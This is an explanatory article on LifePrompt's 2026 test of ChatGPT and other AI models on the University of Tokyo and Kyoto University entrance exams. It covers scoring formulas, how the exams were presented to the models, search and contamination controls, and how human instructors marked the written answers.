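# How LifePrompt tested and graded ChatGPT on the 2026 University of Tokyo and Kyoto University entrance exams

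## The two universities' exams and the April 2026 test

The University of Tokyo and Kyoto University are Japan's two most prestigious national universities, and both admit most of their students by exam. On 27 April 2026, LifePrompt, an AI startup in Tokyo, reported that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had taken that year's entrance exams for both universities and outscored the best applicant either one admitted. In the University of Tokyo's most competitive category, which leads to medicine, ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 and the best successful applicant scored 453, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*.

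LifePrompt, the exam-preparation school Kawaijuku and the business newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun (the Nikkei) took part in the experiment. LifePrompt, headed by Satoshi Endo, had tested earlier OpenAI models on the University of Tokyo's exam in 2024 and 2025. Instructors from Kawaijuku, one of Japan's largest schools of its kind, marked the written answers. Kyodo News credits the experiment to LifePrompt, but Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, which relays the Nikkei's own article of 27 April, describes a joint study by all three organisations that tested models from Google and Anthropic alongside OpenAI's. The Nikkei and LifePrompt had already worked together in January, when they tested several models on the multiple-choice half of the admission process.

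### Two exams, five weeks apart

Applicants to a Japanese national university normally sit two exams. The first is the Common Test, a nationwide multiple-choice exam held each January. In 2026 it fell on 17 and 18 January, according to GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026). The second-stage exam follows in late February, and each university sets and marks its own. Tokyo held its exam on 25 and 26 February 2026, as the prep-school company Nagase noted in *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026). Kyoto University's application guidelines, *令和８年度京都大学一般選抜学生募集要項* (2025), set the same two days. Kyoto also bars its applicants from applying to another national university in the same round, so no human applicant could have sat both exams, let alone placed first in both, in the same year.

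In *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト実施要項* (2025), the education ministry (MEXT) says the Common Test measures how far applicants have mastered the basics of high school. The universities run it jointly with the National Center for University Entrance Examinations, on the same dates and with the same questions everywhere. The ministry wants the test to assess thinking and judgement as well as knowledge, but applicants answer only by filling in marks on a machine-read sheet. Even in mathematics, they mark the digits of a result one by one and get no credit for their working. English has 100 points for reading and 100 for listening, where applicants hear recordings and mark their choices.

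Applicants to Tokyo or Kyoto sit about eight Common Test papers across Japanese, mathematics, science, a foreign language, information studies, and a combined geography, history and civics group. The Japan Association of National Universities' schedule, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト出題教科・科目の出題方法等* (2025), allots 90 minutes and 200 points to Japanese, which covers modern prose, classical Japanese and classical Chinese. In the geography, history and civics group, applicants take one paper (60 minutes, 100 points) or two (120 minutes of answering time, 200 points), and must declare the number when applying. Some pairs are not allowed, such as the two civics papers, and Kyoto's Faculty of Law requires at least one of an applicant's two papers to be in history.

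The Common Test score counts toward an applicant's final total. A university with too many applicants may also use it earlier, to limit who can go on to the second stage. Kyoto's medical course requires at least 700 points out of 1,000, then selects the top scorers for the second stage, up to about three times its number of places.

### What the second-stage papers ask for

In the second stage, applicants mostly give written answers. According to Kyoto University's published statement of what it looks for in each subject, most mathematics questions require a full written argument, and correct reasoning counts as much as the correct answer. Applicants therefore lose points for a gap in the proof even if the answer is right, but get partial credit if they make a mistake only in the last line. In Japanese, applicants explain what a passage means or why a character acts as he does, write Chinese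 characters from memory, and translate classical texts into modern Japanese. The English paper relies heavily on translation both into and out of English. Chemistry applicants write reaction equations and draw structural formulas, and the physics paper mixes short calculations with questions that test reasoning.

Tokyo's papers are broadly similar, and their length limits and non-text material matter for a language model. History questions ask for short essays within a fixed number of characters or lines, and applicants who exceed the limit can lose points. Asia Business Daily reports that some of the AI answers in the 2026 test lost points this way. Tokyo's English paper has a listening section, which Kyoto's lacks, and an answer can be a drawing. The tutor 青戸's *笑える"東大入試!イギリス流ジョークを理解できるか問う、東大の味わい深い良問とは* reprints an old English question that asked applicants to read a description of lines,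 triangles, a spiral and dotted circles and draw the result inside a circle. Such questions are rare, but graphs and diagrams appear regularly in science.

Anyone with the official answer key can check a Common Test score, but a second-stage score depends on a human grader's judgment of how many points an argument deserves. The second stage carries most of the total at both universities.

### How the points add up

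The table lists the points for each part of the exam and the time allowed for the second-stage papers. It covers the two groups of applicants at Tokyo and the two Kyoto courses in LifePrompt's headline results.

| | Tokyo, humanities | Tokyo, science | Kyoto, Law | Kyoto, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 120 (150 min) | 80 (100 min) | 150 (120 min) | 150 (90 min) |
| Mathematics | 80 (100 min) | 120 (150 min) | 150 (120 min) | 250 (150 min) |
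| Foreign language | 120 (120 min) | 120 (120 min) | 200 (120 min) | 300 (120 min) |
| History and geography | 120 (two papers, 150 min) | none | 100 (one paper, 90 min) | none |
| Science | none | 120 (two papers, 150 min) | none | 300 (two papers, 180 min) |
| Second-stage points | 440 | 440 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Common Test after conversion | 110 | 110 | 285 | 275 |
| Total | 550 | 550 | 885 | 1,275 |

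Tokyo's formula is the simpler one. The university sets it out in a note to its table of the previous year's results, *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025). It takes the Common Test score out of 1,000, converts it to a score out of 110, and adds the 440 points of the second-stage exam:

total = (Common Test score × 110 / 1,000) + second-stage score

An applicant who scores 900 on the Common Test therefore gets 99 points toward the final total, and one who scores 800 gets 88. The science applicants' mathematics paper, at 120 points, is worth more than the entire Common Test. Even a perfect multiple-choice score would give an AI model only a fifth of the total, and the rest must come from written answers.

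The formula also clears up a confusion in the coverage. Sankei Human Learning's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams*, a language lesson based on an article from the news site Japan Forward, says ChatGPT took the second-stage exams but gives its scores out of 550, although the second-stage exam has only 440 points. The 550-point figures make sense because LifePrompt also had ChatGPT answer the Common Test and added the two scores, as Kyodo News reported.

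### Tokyo's six categories

These applicants to Tokyo enter one of six categories rather than a faculty, spend their first two years on a broad liberal arts course, and then choose a department, according to the university guide Univpress. Humanities I leads mainly to law, Humanities II to economics, and Humanities III to literature, education and related fields. Natural Sciences I leads mostly to engineering and the physical sciences, Natural Sciences II to biology, agriculture and pharmacy, and Natural Sciences III to medicine. The Japan Forward article reports that ChatGPT beat the top applicant to Tokyo's "Faculty of Medicine", which refers to Natural Sciences III.

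Applicants to the three science categories all sit the same second-stage papers for the same points, as do applicants to the three humanities categories. One total therefore counts for all three categories in a group, so LifePrompt could report just two Tokyo scores for the six categories. The categories differ in how competitive they are. In 2025 the lowest total that won a place was 368.67 out of 550 in Natural Sciences III, 321.00 in Natural Sciences I and 313.15 in Natural Sciences II. The humanities minimums were closer together, ranging from 321.93 to 336.29.

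Humanities applicants choose two papers from Japanese history, world history and geography, and science applicants choose two from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Each paper is worth 60 points. Applicants choose their two long before the exam and prepare for them. An AI model can answer every paper, so someone has to decide which ones count toward its total. Asia Business Daily reports that the 2026 test covered 11 subjects for each university, more than any one applicant takes.

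The decision can change the total score considerably. ChatGPT earned only 25 percent on Tokyo's world history paper, or 15 points out of 60. If it had earned, say, 70 percent on another paper in the group, or 42 points, swapping one for the other would change the humanities total by 27 points, more than ChatGPT's 18-point lead over the best humanities applicant.

### Why Kyoto's totals differ by faculty

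Kyoto admits applicants directly to a faculty, and each faculty decides how much weight to give each subject. The maximum total for 2026 ranged from 750 points in the Faculty of Letters to 1,275 in medicine. Science applicants take a common mathematics paper, but it is worth 200 points for pharmacy, 250 for medicine and 300 for the Faculty of Science. ChatGPT's two Kyoto totals, 771 for Law and 1,176 for medicine, are therefore on different scales.

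The faculties also convert the Common Test differently. Law multiplies the score out of 950 by 0.3, making the test worth 285 points, or 32 percent of the total. The January test counts for more there than at Tokyo. Medicine converts each subject separately. Japanese, mathematics, science and the foreign language are each reduced from 200 points to 50, but the single geography, history or civics paper is reduced from 100 to 50, so a point on that paper is worth twice as much as a point in mathematics. Information studies is reduced from 100 to 25. Together, the subjects are worth 275 points, about 22 percent of the total.

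Listening counts for less at Kyoto than the raw scores suggest. For both courses, Kyoto rescales the English test to 150 points for reading and 50 for listening before applying the conversion. Listening is then worth at most 15 of Law's 885 points and 12.5 of medicine's 1,275, so a model's trouble with audio, or any special help it got with audio, could hardly decide its Kyoto result.

Kyoto's applicants have somewhat fewer options at the second stage than Tokyo's. Kyoto's law applicants choose one paper from Japanese history, world history and geography, while Tokyo's humanities applicants need two. Kyoto's medical applicants choose two sciences from physics, chemistry and biology. Both Kyoto groups may replace English with German, French or Chinese.

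Kyoto also interviews applicants to medicine, on 27 February. The interview carries no points, so leaving it out doesn't affect a chatbot's total out of 1,275. But Kyoto uses it to judge whether an applicant is suited to be a doctor or medical researcher, and can reject an applicant on those grounds however high the exam score. Tokyo likewise interviews applicants to Natural Sciences III, on a third day that its *令和７(2025)年度東京大学入学者募集要項（前期日程）* listed for that category alone in 2025. A total above that of the best successful applicant therefore reflects only the written papers, which don't by themselves decide admission to medicine.

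### Time and working conditions

The papers in Tokyo's second-stage exam total 8 hours and 40 minutes over two days for both humanities and science applicants. Humanities applicants get 150 minutes for Japanese and 100 for mathematics, while science applicants get 100 for Japanese and 150 for mathematics. Kyoto's second-stage papers total 7 hours and 30 minutes for law applicants and 9 hours for medicine applicants. The medicine applicants take both science papers in a single three-hour sitting and decide how to split the time between them.

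Applicants work by hand. Kyoto allows pencils, an eraser, a small sharpener, a plain analogue watch and a few other items such as tissues and eye drops on the desk. It disqualifies anyone caught with a phone, a smartwatch or an electronic dictionary. The time limits also make the papers harder. A strong applicant may know how to solve every mathematics problem but run out of time to write the proofs, so a human score reflects speed and stamina as well as knowledge.

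## How the exam papers were given to the models

LifePrompt gave the 2026 papers to three models, all released before the first exam: Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December. GPT-5.2 came in three versions: Instant for light work, Thinking for tasks with many steps, and Pro for the highest accuracy. LifePrompt used Thinking, so the headline score doesn't come from OpenAI's strongest version. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions in South Korea's college entrance exam.

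The Claude and Gemini models in LifePrompt's test were already a version behind when Tokyo and Kyoto held their own exams in February. Nagase ran a separate test on those two days with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last two of which were released that month. Any ranking of the three companies in LifePrompt's test therefore compares OpenAI's current model with older ones from its rivals. Keeping the older models made sense, though, because the final total adds the January and February scores, and a total that mixed two versions of Claude would not be the score of either one.

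### From the printed page to the answer

Kyodo News reported in April that LifePrompt converted the questions into images and fed them to ChatGPT. The model answered in text, and its answers to the written-response questions went to the Kawaijuku instructors.

The press publishes the exam papers, so LifePrompt didn't need special access to get them. Kyodo News mentions images only for ChatGPT, and only for the two universities' own exams. Gemini and Claude presumably got the same files, but Asia Business Daily, which covers all three models, reports only that the testers "input" the questions. The accounts also don't describe how the company presented the Common Test in January.

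### What a page image demands of a model

Software splits typed text into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and turns each one into a list of numbers that a language model can process. When the input is an image, the software first cuts the page into small squares, and a part of the network trained on pictures turns the squares into similar lists. The model then has to recover the characters from those lists, work out their order and connect them with any figure on the page. Misreading an exponent or minus sign can make a mathematics answer wrong even if the reasoning is sound.

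Reading order is difficult in Japanese. Literary passages run down the page in columns, from right to left, with small phonetic characters beside the rarer words. Classical Chinese passages also have small marks that show a Japanese reader when to skip a character and come back to it. A model that misses one of these marks will read the sentence in the wrong order.

Such marks are also tiny. On an A4 page, an ordinary printed character is about 3.7 millimetres high. If the image of the page is 2,000 pixels tall, that character is about 25 pixels high and a half-size mark is about 12. At 1,000 pixels, those heights fall to about 12 and 6, which is very little for a dense Chinese character. Many AI services shrink large images automatically, so the model may receive a blurry page even if the scan was sharp. The press accounts don't give the image resolution.

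Automatic text extraction would have caused worse problems. Text extracted from the file of Chuo University's 2026 Japanese paper, which is also printed in vertical columns, has one character per line, and even the English word "work" breaks after its first letter. Extraction software can also flatten the fraction a/x into "ax", which is a different expression. Nagase avoided these problems by giving its models typed text, with only the figures and tables as images, so whoever typed the paper did part of the reading for the models.

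In the sciences and geography, a figure often holds information that the text doesn't repeat. In *2026大学入試分析 理科*, the Kawaijuku physics instructor 吉田秀仁 (2026) describes a Common Test paper built around experimental data and graphs, including an experiment that used a smartphone to take measurements. To answer a graph question, a model has to match a curve to its axes and read off a value. With a circuit diagram it has to see which lines meet, and with a map it has to match symbols to a legend or judge a slope from contour lines.

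OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists image perception among the improvements, and the results suggest that ChatGPT handled the page images well. According to Asia Business Daily, it got full marks on all four mathematics papers at the two universities and in Kyoto's chemistry, so it lost no points there to misread formulas. Illegible images probably don't explain its 25 percent in Tokyo's world history either, since Gemini scored 80 percent on that paper, presumably from the same images. Page images made the test harder than typed text would have and closer to what applicants face, and if they affected ChatGPT's total, they most likely lowered it.

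### Whether the models could search the web

ChatGPT can search the web while it answers. With search on, it could have copied model answers, because Japanese preparation schools post them soon after each exam. In a press notice of 5 February 2026, Kawaijuku, whose staff were to mark ChatGPT's work, promised model answers and commentary for the second-stage papers of Tokyo, Kyoto and other universities, with links to the questions on the Sankei newspaper's site.

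For the January Common Test, LifePrompt blocked access to search engines, and ChatGPT answered only from information it had stored, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. GMT8 Press noted that the Nikkei reported the AI results on 20 January, only two days after the test ended.

The evidence that ChatGPT had no internet search is much weaker for the February papers. Kyodo News' April report doesn't mention search, and neither do Asia Business Daily's summary of the Nikkei article or the Yomiuri newspaper story in Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026). According to a Korean broadcast transcript, The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, the testers cut ChatGPT off from internet searches to keep the test fair. The transcript names no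 source for this, and the programme's makers could have carried the detail over from coverage of the January test. But it gives ChatGPT's science total as 503.59, where Kyodo News and the Yomiuri story give 503, so the programme seems to have had a more detailed source than those two reports.

The setting also mattered more for the February exams. LifePrompt announced the results two months after the exams, and the press accounts don't give the date the models answered the questions. If LifePrompt ran them in March or April, complete solutions had been online for weeks.

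ChatGPT's score of 25 percent in world history is some indirect evidence that it could not look up answers. Schools such as Kawaijuku publish model essays for the history papers, and a model with access to them should have scored far higher. LifePrompt most likely handled this the same way in February as in January, but the only direct evidence for February is one unsourced statement in a broadcast.

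### Whether the models could have seen the questions in training

Even when a model doesn't look anything up, an exam's questions or answers may be in its training data, which researchers call contamination. This makes a score hard to interpret, because the model may reproduce a solution it couldn't have worked out.

The dates rule this out for the 2026 questions. GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, is usually given as August 2025, more than four months before the Common Test and almost six before the second-stage exams. Even if the cutoff was somewhat later, OpenAI released the model in December, while the questions were still secret. The Google and Anthropic models came out even earlier, in November. The only remaining possibility is that a company retrained its model on the solutions in the spring and kept the old name, and there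 is no sign of that.

The training cutoff kept the 2026 solutions out of the models' stored knowledge, but only switching off search could stop a model from finding them online during the test. If someone repeats the experiment with a newer model whose training data runs past February 2026, that data may include Kawaijuku's model answers, and switching off search would not stop the model from using them.

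The models have very probably trained on many older Tokyo and Kyoto exam questions, since decades of them are online with worked solutions. Human applicants practise on past papers too, so this counts as preparation, although no applicant gets through nearly as many. The Japanese and English exams also reprint passages from published works, and a model may have trained on the same passage or on a modern translation of a classical text. This would help most in Japanese, but ChatGPT struggled with Tokyo's Japanese exam, so it can't have helped very much there.

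One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on an exam it could have seen with its scores on one it couldn't. lemmata (2025) did this in *ai did well on the 2025 aime* for the AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students. Leading models did about as well on the new 2025 questions as on those from 2024, which eased the suspicion that they had memorised the older set. The press accounts of LifePrompt's test contain no such comparison, but it wasn't really necessary because the dates are so clear.

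### Settings that the press accounts leave out

Repeating the test would require much more information than the models' names. The table lists the main missing details and whether each could have raised or lowered the score.

| Setting | What the press accounts give | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | Up, if it included advice on exam technique |
| Reasoning setting | "Thinking", but no level | Up at a high level, down at a low one |
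| Number of runs | Nothing | None on average if every run counted |
| Choice among runs | Nothing | Up, if LifePrompt kept the best |
| Code tools | Nothing | Up, mainly in mathematics and science |
| Length instructions | Nothing, though some answers ran too long | Down, if they were missing or unclear |
| Listening questions | Nothing | Up with a written script, down if ChatGPT got no credit |
| Drawn figures | Nothing | Up if a description was enough, down if it earned nothing |

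**Prompts.** A bare request to answer the questions in the images would show what an ordinary user gets. A longer prompt could ask for complete proofs, or for a plan before each essay. LifePrompt had the experience to write a prompt like that. In October 2025 its head, Satoshi Endo, gave a talk to an education council of the Tokyo metropolitan government. His slides, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*, list five earlier exam tests going back to July 2023 but include no prompts or settings. The company also had a commercial interest in a good result, since it helps businesses adopt AI. The slides present the exam series as a sign that anyone will soon be able to hire a University of Tokyo-level brain cheaply. None of this means that LifePrompt coached the model, and any coaching it did give did not lead to a good result in world history.

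**Reasoning settings.** Users of GPT-5.2 can choose how much reasoning it does before it answers, and careful testers report that setting with the score. For example, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a round-up of early results, reports a score of 73 on one widely used index for "GPT-5.2 (high)". A product name is even less specific. In Jung's Korean test in November 2026, the free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of 46 mathematics questions right, more than six months after LifePrompt announced ChatGPT's full marks in mathematics at Tokyo and Kyoto. Jung warned that the test was not a controlled ranking, because settings, timing and tool use differed between models. The same caution applies to the order of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in LifePrompt's results.

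Time was hardly a constraint, even though more reasoning takes longer. Nagase's models finished each mathematics paper in under 20 minutes, while Tokyo gives applicants 100 or 150 minutes.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. MathArena, the site behind the AIME results that lemmata discussed, gives every model each question four times and separates the questions a model always gets right from those it gets right only sometimes. LifePrompt's score is a fair estimate if it ran the papers once or averaged several runs. If it kept the best run, the score is too high, since an applicant to Tokyo has only one attempt.

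How much too high the score is depends on how much the totals vary between runs. If they follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that adds about 12 points to ChatGPT's total. The standard deviation would have to be about 15 points to explain the whole 18-point lead over the best humanities applicant, which is conceivable for essay papers. Explaining the 50-point lead in science would require a standard deviation of 43 points, which is hard to believe for a model that got full marks in mathematics.

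Picking the best answer to each question separately would inflate the score much more. If the model gets a question right 70 percent of the time, keeping the best of three attempts raises that to 97 percent. But the person choosing would need to know which answer was best, and for the written papers that means having all of them marked first.

ChatGPT can write and run short programs while it works, even with web search switched off. A program can check an integral numerically, count cases by brute force or enlarge part of an image. Applicants do all their calculations by hand. A program wouldn't write the proof that earns most of the marks, but it would catch slips, which can raise a very good mathematics score to a perfect one.

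Tokyo sets some length limits in lines on the answer sheet. A model that produces plain text has no lines to fill, so someone has to convert these limits into character counts. Nagase counted 30 characters to a line, so a three-line answer could have up to 90. If a model used 40 characters to a line instead, it would write 120, enough to fill four lines. LifePrompt's models lost points for overlong answers, perhaps because they failed to follow a clear limit or because nobody had spelled the limit out. In the second case, the human applicants had an advantage.

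### Recordings and drawings

Listening questions fit badly with a procedure that gives the model page images and gets text back. GPT-5.2 accepts text and images but not sound, so LifePrompt must have handled these questions differently. It could have given ChatGPT the written script, transcribed the recording with other software, or left the questions out.

A script turns a listening test into a reading test, which is easier because the model can reread sentences and doesn't have to tell voices apart. In *2026大学入試分析 英語*, 江本祐一 (2026), another Kawaijuku instructor, notes that the 2026 Common Test included a three-person conversation. Applicants had to keep track of who held which opinion by ear, whereas a script usually includes each speaker's name.

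Common Test listening is worth at most 11 of Tokyo's 550 points after conversion. The listening section of Tokyo's own English paper is worth another 30 if it carries a quarter of that paper's 120 points. Kyodo News reported that ChatGPT scored 90 percent in English, apparently on Tokyo's paper. It couldn't have done so without credit for a quarter of the points, so either it received the listening material in some form, or the testers dropped the section and scaled up the rest. In humanities, ChatGPT beat the best applicant by 18 points, so how the testers handled listening could have decided whether it finished ahead.

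Drawings raise a similar problem when the models answer. The first question on Kyoto's 2026 mathematics paper for science applicants defines a curve that depends on a number a. Applicants must find every pair (a, k) for which the curve meets the horizontal line y = k exactly twice, then draw the set of those pairs on a plane. The answer is the region where a lies between 1 and e and k lies between e²/a² and 1/(log a)², excluding its edges. Writing those inequalities completes the mathematics, but the question also requires the drawing.

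Tokyo's mathematics exam also had a question of this type. In Nagase's test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the formulas but couldn't produce the figure. In LifePrompt's test, however, ChatGPT earned all 120 points on Tokyo's science mathematics paper, according to Asia News Network, and lost none on Kyoto's mathematics paper or on its chemistry paper, which included structural formulas. So either ChatGPT drew the figures, perhaps by running code, or the instructors accepted a description in words and symbols. An applicant who handed in only the inequalities would probably lose a few points. Even if Tokyo's markers had given no points for the whole question, ChatGPT would have lost about 20 points, assuming the paper's six questions count equally, and would still have finished some 30 points ahead of the best applicant to Natural Sciences III.

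## The multiple-choice Common Test scores

On 20 January 2026, LifePrompt announced that ChatGPT had scored 97 percent across 15 subjects. It got full marks in nine of them, its first perfect scores in the company's tests. Kyodo News named mathematics, chemistry, information studies, and politics and economy among the nine, and reported that Japanese was the weakest subject, at 90 percent. With every paper on a 100-point scale, ChatGPT averaged 96.9 points per subject and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91.4, according to GMT8 Press, which relayed a report by the Nikkei, LifePrompt's partner in the test.

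Neither article lists the 15 subjects, but there are exactly 15 main Common Test papers if English reading and listening count separately. The others are Japanese, two mathematics papers, five in geography, history and civics, four in science, and information studies. If that is the list, the unpublished scores can't have varied much. ChatGPT lost about 46.5 of 1,500 points, including 10 in Japanese. Nine papers were perfect, so it lost some 36 points on the other five and averaged about 93 on them. Japanese was its lowest score, so it got about 90 or more on every paper.

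### Marking against an official key

Marking these answers takes no judgment, because a person or a program only has to compare each one with the answer key and add up the points. Under its rules for the 2026 test, the National Center for University Entrance Examinations publishes the questions, the correct answers and the points each is worth soon after the exam.

A few questions have extra rules, which the educational publisher Obunsha lists with the key in *2026年 共通テスト 小問別正答率* (2026). One question in English reading requires four answers and gives 3 points only if all four are right. A question in the Japanese paper asks for two options and gives 3 points for each correct one. In Japanese history, applicants who choose option 1 in one box must choose option 5 in the next, and those who choose option 2 must choose option 6. These rules are fixed in advance, so two people who mark the same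 answers get the same total.

LifePrompt therefore couldn't mark ChatGPT generously without contradicting a public key. Outsiders would still need ChatGPT's individual answers to check the 97 percent score, and the press reports give only totals. Outsiders also can't tell from the key how the company handled the listening recordings or whether it ran each paper more than once. The answers were online so soon after the exam that the score is meaningful only because LifePrompt blocked search engines.

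### From 15 papers to one applicant's score

Each applicant takes only some of the 15 papers. Humanities applicants to the University of Tokyo take Japanese, English and mathematics for 200 points each, and two papers in geography, history and civics, plus science and information studies, for 100 points each, for a total of 1,000 points. Kyodo News reported that ChatGPT scored 97 percent in 2026 on the papers that Humanities I applicants typically choose, up from 91 percent in 2025 and 66 percent in 2024.

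The average over 15 subjects is also 97 percent, partly by coincidence, because the two figures weight the papers differently. Japanese is one of 15 subjects in the average but makes up a fifth of the applicant's 1,000 points. ChatGPT scored 90 percent in Japanese, which accounts for about 20 of the roughly 30 points it lost. It lost only about 10 of the 800 points for the applicant's other subjects.

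The choice of papers matters much less here than in the second stage. If LifePrompt had swapped a paper on which ChatGPT scored 100 for one on which it scored 90, the applicant's score would have fallen by 10 points out of 1,000.

IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) compares the 97 percent with a figure of 89 percent from Kawaijuku. This is the school's estimate of the Common Test score that would give an applicant a 50 percent chance of admission to Humanities I in 2026. It isn't a pass mark or an average of the people admitted, and the university doesn't set it. IntelliNews reported the estimate on 21 January, five weeks before the second-stage exam, whose written papers would mostly decide which applicants at that level got in. ChatGPT scored 80 points out of 1,000 above the estimate, a lead of less than 9 points once Tokyo converts the Common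 Test to its 110-point scale.

### The rise since 2024

ChatGPT scored 66 percent in 2024, 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026. Both the model and the exam changed each year, so some of the improvement could come from differences between the exams. For example, information studies joined the Common Test only in 2025. Without it, the humanities set was worth 900 points in 2024. A perfect score on an extra 100-point subject would have raised that year's result from 66 percent to a little over 69, so the new subject accounts for at most about 3 points of the 25-point rise from 2024 to 2025.

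The 2025 papers were also fairly easy. In *2025年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2025), Obunsha put the national average at almost 60 percent and noted that averages tend to be high in a year of major changes. But in *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), it called a fall of only 2.9 percentage points fairly large. ChatGPT's score rose by much more than that, 25 points, from 2024 to 2025, so most of the improvement almost certainly came from better models. ChatGPT gained less from 2025 to 2026, but on papers that people found harder.

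LifePrompt's first trial, in July 2023, also used the Common Test, but neither Endo's slides nor the press reports include a score for it, so the published trend has only three data points.

### How hard the papers were for people

About 464,000 people sat the 2026 Common Test. Obunsha's 2026 summary of the official results gives a national average of 56.6 percent across a typical set of papers, down from 59.5 percent the year before. The table lists the papers for which Kyodo News gave ChatGPT's score, plus physics, with all figures on a 100-point scale. Full marks in "mathematics" is assumed to mean full marks on both mathematics papers. The last column shows the lowest score in roughly the top 4 percent of test-takers.

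| Paper | ChatGPT, 2026 | National average, 2026 | National average, 2025 | Top 4 percent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 47.2 | 53.5 | 82 |
| Mathematics II, B and C | 100 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 92 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 94 |
| Information studies | 100 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 85 |
| Politics and economy | 100 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 91 |
| Japanese | 90 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 85.5 |
| Physics | not published, about 90 or more | 45.6 | 59.0 | 81 |

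The average physics score fell by 13.41 points to its lowest since the Common Test's predecessor began in 1990. Obunsha attributes the drop to questions that rarely appear in textbooks and that applicants couldn't answer from memory alone. Almost the same number of people took physics in both years, so the drop reflects a harder paper rather than a different group of applicants. ChatGPT scored about twice the average or more.

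The average score in information studies fell by 12.67 points, partly because the average in the subject's first year had been unusually high. The paper also had more text and diagrams than in 2025, and Obunsha thinks some applicants ran out of time, which is much less of a problem for a language model. The Japanese average fell by 10.30 points on that paper's 200-point scale, while the chemistry average rose by 11.52 points from a record low.

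News reports from January may give slightly different averages. Obunsha's interim table of 21 January lists 47.46 for physics and 59.76 for information studies, because the centre had counted fewer than half of the papers by then. The centre can raise scores when the averages of subjects in the same group differ greatly, for example by 20 points. It did not raise any scores in 2026 because the largest gap that counted was 11.31 points, between chemistry and physics.

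Full marks in mathematics required correct answers to parts that very few test-takers got right, and ChatGPT answered all of them correctly. Only 2.68 percent of test-takers correctly answered the last part of the first question in Mathematics I and A, the lowest rate in any of the 19 main papers that Obunsha analysed. The answer was three digits, so a blind guess had at best about a one in a thousand chance. Only 6.25 percent correctly answered the last part of the third question, and only 3.07 percent the last part of the fourth. Many test-takers probably never reached these parts in the 70 minutes allowed.

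Questions that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a model. ChatGPT got full marks on a mathematics paper where the national average was 47 percent, and did worst in Japanese, where the average was 58 percent.

Most of the test-takers in these averages weren't applying to Tokyo, so the averages are a better measure of how hard the papers were than of how strong ChatGPT's rivals were. Kawaijuku's 89 percent is a more relevant comparison, and it shows that serious applicants to Humanities I also scored near the top of the scale. ChatGPT's weakest result, 90 percent in Japanese, would still put it in the top 4 percent nationally, since it scored 180 points out of 200 and that group began at 171.

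### Scores near the ceiling

ChatGPT got a perfect score in nine of the 15 subjects, so even a much stronger model could only tie with it in those nine. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, because a perfect score doesn't show how much harder the questions could have been. Scoring 100 percent on the whole Humanities I set would add only 3.3 points to ChatGPT's Tokyo total, which is out of 550.

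The test still separated OpenAI's model from Google's in January. Gemini lost 8.6 points per subject and ChatGPT lost 3.1. The difference came to more than 80 points over the 15 papers, too many to result from one or two mistakes. But ChatGPT had few points left to gain, and models have improved since.

South Korea's college entrance exam also has an official answer key, and some models get all or nearly all of its questions right. Claude Opus 5.5 got its perfect score in Jung's test with a prompt that only asked it to solve the questions. The free version of the AI search tool Perplexity got 71 of the 74. It made one error and left two questions blank because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the files. Even free ChatGPT, which struggled with the mathematics, got all 28 English reading questions right. An exam like this can still reveal a weak model or trouble reading figures, but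 it can't rank the models that get everything right.

ChatGPT's 90 percent in Japanese may reflect only three wrong answers, which would be thin evidence of a general weakness. Single questions on that paper are worth up to 8 points, so three could account for the 20 points it lost, and one more correct answer could have lifted the score to 93 or 94 percent. The paper also asks applicants to pick the best of several interpretations written by the examiners, not to organise a text themselves. IntelliNews nonetheless took the score as a sign that ChatGPT still has trouble organising and synthesising complex Japanese text.

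A machine-read sheet records only the chosen answer, so a correct answer earns full points whether the test-taker reasoned well, ruled out the other options or guessed. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The sheet also can't show whether a model can write a proof without gaps, or select the relevant facts and fit them into a short essay.

ChatGPT appears to have done far better in world history on the multiple-choice Common Test than on the University of Tokyo's written exam. The 15 Common Test papers it took in January almost certainly included world history. If so, it scored about 90 percent or more on that paper, because its lowest score, in Japanese, was about 90 percent. The same model earned 25 percent on Tokyo's written world history paper.

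## How Kawaijuku instructors marked the written answers

Tokyo and Kyoto don't publish complete answer keys for their second-stage exams, so LifePrompt needed people to mark most of ChatGPT's work. Kyodo News reported that it used instructors from Kawaijuku because the answers included essays. According to Asia News Network, the instructors marked the written answers, so LifePrompt may have marked the rest itself, such as any multiple-choice questions in the English papers.

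Essays and proofs need a marker who knows the subject, because there is more than one way to get them right. Applicants may solve a geometry problem with vectors or with trigonometry, for example, and either solution deserves full marks if every step is valid. The marker has to follow an unfamiliar argument, decide whether it is correct, and know what a high-school student may assume without proof.

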